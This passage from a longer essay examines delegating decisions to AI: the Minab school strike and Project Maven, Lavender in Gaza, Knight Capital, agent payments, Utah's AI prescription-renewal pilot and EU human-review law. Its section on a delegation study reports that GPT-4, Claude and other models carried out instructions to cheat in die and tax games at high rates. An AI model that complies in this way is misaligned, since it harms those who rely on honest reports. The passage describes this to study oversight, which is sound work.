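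*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once been part of that base. Satellite images show that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers disappeared, and the building gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. The school had also been visible online for years.

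Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commanders with information on foreign forces, still listed the building as part of the base. CENTCOM officers reportedly used that entry to set the strike coordinates without checking it against current images. This account comes from press reports of a preliminary military inquiry, which Just Security summarises.

The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but the note got lost between systems that did not communicate with each other. An American official gave AP a similar account, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The official said different intelligence and military staffs had not shared the discovery widely enough, so the people who developed targets did not know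 the building was a school.

The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Bryant said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office's staff, which stopped its work on updating the list.

Using computer vision to compare old and new satellite images could also have caught the error. Reviewers would normally have asked for this if they had noticed anything odd in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked. A reviewer who saw only a recent image and an old label would have had little reason to.

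Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran restricted access and shut down the internet.

| Who counted | Deaths at the school |
|---|---|
| Press reports in March 2026 | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 |
| Airwars | 157 people named; total between 157 and 168 |

The March figure appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and in *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the prosecutor's count, and *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the UN mission's. The mission's combined total for two strikes, at Minab and in the city of Lamerd, was at least 178, including 22 at Lamerd, which implies at least 156 at Minab (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran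 strikes*, The Korea Times, 2026). Some officials used higher figures. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "a reported 168" in a March statement published by OHCHR (2026). Airwars named 157 people, of whom 123 were children.

### Old data, haste or AI

People who have investigated the strike disagree about its cause. The Pentagon's inquiry, which should be the best informed, remains unpublished. Shalev reports that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded in May that it "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and did not think the US was responsible.

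Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say built the target list and missed both the changes to the site and the public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have found the school. But according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus, who accepts that AI helped with targeting, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

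These accounts are compatible. If people left a wrong entry in a database that Maven drew on, Maven could have recommended the school without having made the original mistake. Just Security warns that such software can make an old error look like fresh analysis. Officials have said AI is unlikely to have caused the error, but a recommendation from Maven could still have made reviewers less likely to look for it.

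A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing followed naturally from cuts to civilian protection and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. If so, more careful commanders using the same software might have avoided the bombing. Reports of bypassed warnings also support this explanation, but outsiders cannot check them until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. *UN Report* (Anzalone 2026) quotes its finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the US had acted recklessly. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already rejected the idea of a blameless mistake. Before the mission reported, Just Security also saw a violation of the laws of war but thought a war-crimes prosecution unlikely without evidence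 of intent. None of these legal conclusions depends on whether the recommendation came from Maven.

Old data can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. The pace of the Iran campaign could still have mattered by leaving less time to find old errors, but extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check new evidence. Suppose an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander each catch nine out of ten wrong entries. If each uses separate evidence, only one wrong entry in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same DIA entry, a wrong entry can get past them every time, however long they spend on it. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own had the same problem.

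CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir has changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Both changes give more of the checking to software. This could work well for catching errors like the one at Minab, because software can compare thousands of old and new images without getting tired. It would work less well if the new check drew on the same databases as the recommendation.

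### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Journalists have reported that Israeli reviewers made little effort to check targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender. It reportedly scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

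One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew from checking a sample that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Keating repeats its description of the officers as a "rubber stamp". If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Twenty seconds each for the whole list would have taken one officer 206 hours, or about five working weeks. (*+972* did not report that the army attacked everyone on the list.)

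The number of suspects also depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, one of the officers told the magazine. As in lending, whoever moved that threshold decided thousands of cases at once.

The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that army rules required analysts to examine independently whether each target met the legal conditions. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the system. The army was partly describing the procedure analysts had to follow, whereas the officers were describing what they did under pressure to produce targets. Analysts could therefore have kept formal authority while Lavender's output determined most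 decisions.

### Who trusts the machine

If *+972* described the officers' behaviour correctly, it could reflect orders and workload more than trust in software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested trust separately in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated military task. They gave a first answer, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how they described the adviser's competence and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

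People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their own competence. Participants' confidence, the difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how much they trusted the advice.

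The result suggests that a short introduction to a targeting system could make some users trust it too much. It does not prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people instead of testing the same people before and after training. The participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake. Trained officers might be more careful, or more deferential if their superiors had chosen the system.

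A recent incident shows how a single trusted report could matter even without a list of 1,000 targets. On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the Iran war because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating's summary of the story, the belief came from an "entirely false" intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI, and military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

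CNN's report does not make clear how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light, so Keating goes further than the evidence allows in treating this as a textbook example of automation bias. The AI may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread a correct summary. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question their sources. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from. The danger increases at each step up the chain of command, because a commander who receives a confidently worded report may not know that AI helped write it.

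### Did Maven reduce harm in Somalia?

Supporters of military AI argue that better detection should spare civilians. Shabibi looked for evidence of this in Somalia, where the US had been carrying out covert strikes for years before Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian casualties, had data on alleged American strikes from before and after its arrival. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures.

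| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI made targeting more precise.

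But the comparison cannot isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement that strikes there be near certain not to harm civilians. The looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the Intercept, which published the study with Airwars, calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the data also cannot rule out that harm would have been worse without it.

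To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to record which strikes relied on Maven, what it recommended and what reviewers changed. Researchers could then compare strikes under the same rules of engagement. The records would also show how often reviewers rejected a recommendation, though, as with insurance, a low rejection rate could mean either good software or careless review.

### "Appropriate" human judgment

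The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and it does not define "appropriate".

In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that its requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the kind of fighting and the circumstances. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire, so the captain exercises judgment mostly by deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. An attack on a building that has stood in the same place for years leaves time to examine the target much more closely. On this reading, 86 seconds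 could be ample for one decision and far too little for another.

The directive's strictest procedure applies to autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Senior officials must review most of these before development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. Maven does not fire weapons, so if an officer picks a target from its suggestions and a ship launches a missile at it, the attack does not need this review, even if the officer accepts every suggestion. The directive therefore regulates software that proposes 1,000 targets to people under time pressure much less strictly than weapons that choose their own targets.

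As a department policy, the directive is also easier to change than a law. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to it but has not made its standard of human judgment law. The Pentagon was still using the 2023 version in February 2026, when OpenAI's agreement to supply it with AI cited that text. In late September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI, according to Keating, which makes the meaning of "appropriate" more pressing.

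### Control by design or by approval

Writers at the US Military Academy at West Point have argued that people should exercise control mainly when they design a system. At that stage they can choose its data, set its cut-offs, test it and limit where commanders may use it. An operator who gets a recommendation during a battle has little time and cannot see most of those choices, so clicking "approve" may add almost no human control.

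The limits on reviewers' time support this argument. Suppose Maven's designers make it withhold any building unless its file includes both an image from the past 30 days and a comparison with older images. The rule would cover all 1,000 targets on the first day of a war without taking any of the reviewers' time. At Minab, such a comparison could have shown the new fence and entrances. The changes Palantir made afterwards were also design changes.

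Critics agree that human approval has often become nominal. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that it may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If reviewers lack time, a military can give them more by striking fewer targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* faults the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that he also sees a risk that people will rely too much on the machine and cut short critical review.

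Design is also limited by what engineers can foresee. They can predict that some buildings will change use, but not which ones. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and whether a target is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time. Engineers can require a recent image, but someone still has to recognise that a painted rectangle on the asphalt is a playground. Engineers also don't choose the pace of a campaign. If a system was tested at 100 targets a day, a commander can run it at 1,000 without changing the code.

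The West Point argument is therefore strongest for errors that designers can foresee, but it is a weak reason to care less about approval. An army can check fixed targets over the months before a war and again with new images just before a strike, so it does not have to choose between early preparation and careful approval. It cannot prepare this way for a vehicle like the one in Syria. The commander may have only minutes to decide, and much depends on whether the designers chose to show only a box around the vehicle or also the system's uncertainty and what information it lacks about the people inside.

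## Systems that act without approval of each step

The commander in Syria at least approved the attack on the vehicle. Share trading is too fast for a person to approve each trade, so investors and brokers instruct software beforehand, and it then trades on its own. They hand over less judgment when their instructions are more specific.

### One portfolio, three instructions

In an invented example, a woman who works for an airline has savings of $1 million. Half of it is in 10,000 of the airline's shares, at $50 each. Another $300,000 is in a fund that follows the whole stock market, and $200,000 is in cash. She could give trading software any of three instructions:

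- An exact order: sell 10,000 airline shares at $50.
- A mandate with limits: sell the 10,000 shares by 4 pm, for no less than $48 each.
- A goal: reduce my risk.

| Question | Exact order | Mandate | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as risk? | Client | Client | Software |
| Which assets to sell, and how many? | Client | Client | Software |
| What is the lowest acceptable price? | Client | Client | Software |
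| When to sell, and in what portions? | Client | Software | Software |
| Who places the trades? | Software | Software | Software |

The exact order delegates only execution, so the software sells nothing if nobody will pay $50. Under the mandate, the software has to choose between selling quickly, which may push the price down, and waiting, which exposes her to bad news about the airline. That takes some judgment, but she knows that at 4 pm she will either have sold all her shares for at least $480,000 or still own some of them.

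The goal is much looser. A common measure of risk is volatility, the standard deviation of a portfolio's yearly return. Suppose the airline's shares have a volatility of 40 per cent, the fund has a volatility of 15 per cent, and their correlation is 0.6. All four trades in the table then reduce her risk.

| Trade | Volatility of her savings | Loss on the shares if the airline fails |
|---|---|---|
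| None | 23% | $500,000 |
| Sell the fund and hold cash | 20% | $500,000 |
| Sell half the airline shares and hold cash | 13% | $250,000 |
| Swap all the airline shares for the fund | 12% | $0 |
| Sell all the airline shares and hold cash | 4.5% | $0 |

Selling the fund satisfies the instruction, but she could still lose her job and half her savings in the same week. Selling all the airline shares for cash minimizes volatility, but she gives up most of the return she could expect from shares. If she needs $400,000 for a house in March, volatility may be the wrong measure. The software has to decide which of these she cares about, and she may not notice that she left it that decision.

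### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Delegating only execution can still be unsafe, even when people keep all the judgment. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had filled the original order. It did not choose which shares to trade or how many.

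The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, reconstructed what went wrong on 1 August 2012 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's router had an old function called Power Peg, which repeated an action until a running count of the shares already traded showed that it should stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the count to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

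In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The code reused the marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required it.

When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying the marker started Power Peg on the eighth server. Because Power Peg no longer counted completed trades, it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

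Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. From 8.01 that morning, 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

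The technicians then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so orders now triggered it there as well.

### Limits and kill switches

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that check orders before they go out. The controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight Capital had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule.

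A pre-trade limit, like a lender's cut-off, is a judgment made in advance. Someone decides how large a position the firm can bear, and the software enforces that decision faster than any person could. The table shows estimates of what would have happened at Knight if its positions had grown steadily and its losses had stayed proportional to them.

| What stops the router | Time taken | Unwanted positions | Loss |
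|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $2 million | Under 1 second | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| Automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| A person, after five minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| What actually happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The growth was probably not steady, because removing the new code made the fault worse. Smaller positions might also have lost less relative to their size, since the router's own trades were moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, those trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10 per cent. But even a fairly alert person would have been far slower than an automatic limit.

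Choosing a limit is harder than enforcing it. A firm-wide limit of $2 million would have halted a broker of Knight's size on any normal morning, while a limit of $5 billion would have allowed most of the losses. Whoever sets the limit has to weigh the cost of stopping good trades against the cost of letting a fault continue.

Firms must also decide in advance who may use a kill switch, which cuts a system off from the market entirely, and when. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. SMARS alone carried about 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it by mistake would have caused a costly interruption. Without a rule to rely on, a technician may be tempted to leave the system running while looking for the bug.

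Limits on size do little to prevent poor judgment. Software could sell the airline employee's fund and keep her airline shares without exceeding any cap on trade size. She would need a different kind of limit, such as holding no more than 10 per cent of her savings in one company. But she would think of that limit only if she already knew that her employer's shares were her main risk.

The SEC's rule applies no matter who or what chooses the trades. It covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection, so a broker must also check orders from a customer's AI agent. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule gives regulators a way to deal with runaway orders from AI agents without a special rule for AI. It does not help a customer whose agent makes small, valid but unsuitable trades, because it protects brokers and markets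 rather than the customer's plans.

### Signed permission to spend

Payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, so a shop that gets an order from an AI agent can't tell whether anyone authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for such purchases, is meant to provide proof of authorisation. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

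AP2 records permission in cryptographically signed mandates, so others can check who signed them and whether anyone has altered them since. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two linked mandates, a checkout mandate that covers what the customer is buying and a payment mandate that covers how she pays.

If the customer is present, she approves the final basket, which amounts to an exact order. Her agent sends the signed payment mandate to the company that holds her payment details, which returns a payment credential. The shop checks that the basket matches the one it created and then starts the payment, as the payments vendor Eco explains.

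A shopper who won't be present when an AI agent buys for her signs limits beforehand. According to Eco, a payment mandate can include a budget, permitted payees and payment methods, a range of dates, and how often the agent may buy. The checkout mandate can name acceptable shops and items. Her card issuer can also see that an agent is paying and whether she was present, according to PayPal.

A customer might let an agent buy running shoes for up to $120 from either of two shops by Friday. When the agent buys a pair, the shop and the payment processor return receipts. Either side can use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute.

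| What goes wrong | What the signed records show |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $150 | The price is over her budget, so the payment should fail |
| The shop takes the money and sends nothing | The shop accepted the order and the processor took the payment |
| The agent buys trail shoes for $118, but she runs on roads | The purchase was within her limits |
| She approves a basket with trail shoes in it herself | She signed for that pair |

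The records are least useful when the agent buys trail shoes in her absence. They prove what she allowed, but not that the agent interpreted her wishes correctly. She could have excluded trail shoes if she had thought of it, just as the airline employee could have limited how much she held in one company.

AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but leaves others to settle them. Under an earlier version, quoted in Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, a card network, wallet operator or government agency would use the mandates to decide whether the customer, the shop or the card issuer bore the loss. An AI agent would be liable only if one of its important decisions had been wrong. This presumably means the company behind the agent would be liable, since software has no money of its own. The same version distinguished wrong purchases that the customer had approved from those she had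 not, as the last two rows of the table do.

### What people ask for when they can be vague

The shoe buyer is vague by accident, but people may also prefer vague instructions because a machine can then cheat for them without being asked. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game. Participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. An honest report would earn 35 cents on average, and a report of ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine do it.

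| How participants instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No machine | 95% |
| Rules: state which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Example data: choose an honest, a partly honest or an always-six set of past reports | About 50% |
| Goal: set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. Explicit rules are like an exact order, since a participant who wants to cheat has to write down that a 2 should become a 6, while a participant using the dial only has to set it toward more profit.

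Part of the fall in honesty may come from the dial's design. Only one of its seven settings was for full accuracy, so someone choosing at random would count as dishonest six times out of seven, close to the observed rate. But random choice can't explain how much people cheated. Between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated to the full extent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, compared with about a sixth if they had chosen at random.

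In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for people and some for AI models. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty in the die game, and participants did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from humans. A second task imitated tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the amount they declared went to the Red Cross. They intended to declare slightly less through a machine than through a human, on average 83 per cent of their income compared with 85 per cent.

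Humans and machines differed far more in whether they obeyed. The next table shows how often each followed instructions to cheat as much as possible. The humans could earn a bonus by complying.

| Task | Humans | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die game | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

Other models behaved much like GPT-4. In the die game, Llama 3.3 complied in 79 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98 per cent. Köbis and colleagues reduced compliance by adding warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction, worked best, and a general reminder about fairness had less effect. An operator who wanted to protect a real system this way would have to foresee each kind of cheating and forbid it.

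These models are now outdated, and newer ones may refuse more often, so the obedience rates are a poor guide to current systems. The first two experiments don't have this weakness, because they measured what people asked for and involved no language model. However, the stakes were only a few cents, and people might be more careful with a real tax return. Even so, an employer who replaces staff with software may unknowingly lose a safeguard, because some employees refuse to carry out dishonest instructions.

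### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing an AI agent, owned by the health technology company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions. Its mandate is narrow, but the state plans to widen it in stages. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

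The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms. The AI may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and two common blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also left injected drugs off the list.

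A renewal goes through several checks:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle.
2. The system looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription database. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The AI asks about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests, and whether the drug is working.
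4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any time. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a doctor. In January, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI did not clear, according to Medical Economics (2026).

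Human review becomes lighter as the trial goes on.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent, afterwards |

In the first phase a human is in the loop, and from the second phase the AI works under a mandate. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Officials therefore have to judge when the AI is safe enough. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase. This would be far fewer than the agreement requires, though the state can amend the agreement in writing.

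### Results from the first phase

The trial began in January 2026 and was still in its first phase about seven months later. A data sheet from the state's AI office gives results for the first five months as percentages. The table applies those percentages to 1,000 requests, though the real number of requests was smaller.

| Outcome | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
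| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second approved | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor approved | 22 |
| AI referred the case, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the case, and the doctor found this too cautious | 87 |

When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, she wanted something more, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Not all 22 cases were therefore dangerous prescriptions. But in the third phase such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, and a sample of 5 to 10 per cent would catch only one or two of them, after the fact. Sampling can show how often the AI makes mistakes, but it protects few of the patients affected by them.

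The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. Like the academics who read the notes from Kano, they could not see what the AI had failed to find out. The state has begun an independent review.

About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

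With so few patients, the absence of serious harm is also weak evidence of safety. If none of the first 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the upper limit would be 0.24 per cent, or about 1 patient in 400.

Doctronic and the state differ in tone about the 87 overcautious referrals. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Tuning would move the cut-off for approval, which would reduce unnecessary referrals but risk more unsafe renewals. The agreement does not specify how many unnecessary referrals are acceptable to prevent one unsafe renewal.

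### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also disputed that prescription renewals are routine, arguing that each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

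The state refused a day later. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the AI had to make the same assessment a doctor would. This is a strong reply for the first phase, but the board was objecting to a system designed to issue renewals later without a doctor approving each one. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

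Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the AI with. The board described how a careful doctor renews a prescription. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew without contacting the patient, in which case an AI that asks eight sets of questions might be an improvement. When the state considered in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the AI should need the health record from the patient's regular doctor, it weighed the advantages of having the record against how much doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. A trial that compared the AI's patients with similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions in the usual way would give a clearer answer than agreement rates.

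### Who answers for a bad renewal

The agreement treats professional discipline and compensation separately. The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals within the agreed terms. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if she has had no direct contact with the patient. In the third phase, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw it, leaving her with formal authority over the decision but almost no real authority.

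Injured patients keep all their legal remedies, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state offices involved. It is less clear whether a court would hold the company responsible as it would a doctor. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled this, mostly because nobody had asked them to. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI.

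In October, Utah expanded the programme by approving three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new uses include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and outside evaluators will take part (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

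On 24 November Utah published a draft law for its 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system would take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system could act before a provider reviews the case if it followed a protocol approved in advance. An integrated autonomous system could diagnose, treat or prescribe without what the draft calls "meaningful review". The company behind such a system would be liable as a health care provider, without protection from malpractice claims.

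Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's first phase could meet that standard, but its second could not. Even if doctors read all 1,000 renewals, they would do so after the prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy.

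## Rules that require a human, and who answers for errors

Utah's draft defines meaningful review only for clinical AI. Other lawmakers' rules cover many fields and differ on when a person has really made a decision. Suppose screening software gives a recruiter 1,000 recommendations, each to interview or reject an applicant. She spends 30 seconds on each and accepts 990. Her employer describes all 1,000 decisions as hers.

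### One recruiter under four laws

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

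A decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person has touched the file. European data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement", which would include paying someone just to click. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the earlier step of producing a score counts as the decision if a lender draws strongly on that score. The GDPR sets no minimum time for review, so the recruiter's employer would have to show what she considered in her 30 seconds. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list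 of conditions under which companies may automate such decisions, but its text kept the word "solely".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems, including hiring software, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

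Article 14 concerns what a person is able to do, so the recruiter's employer might comply even if she accepted every recommendation, as long as she understood the software and could overrule and stop it. Xu reads the Act as a duty to let a person decide every case, which goes beyond this wording. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

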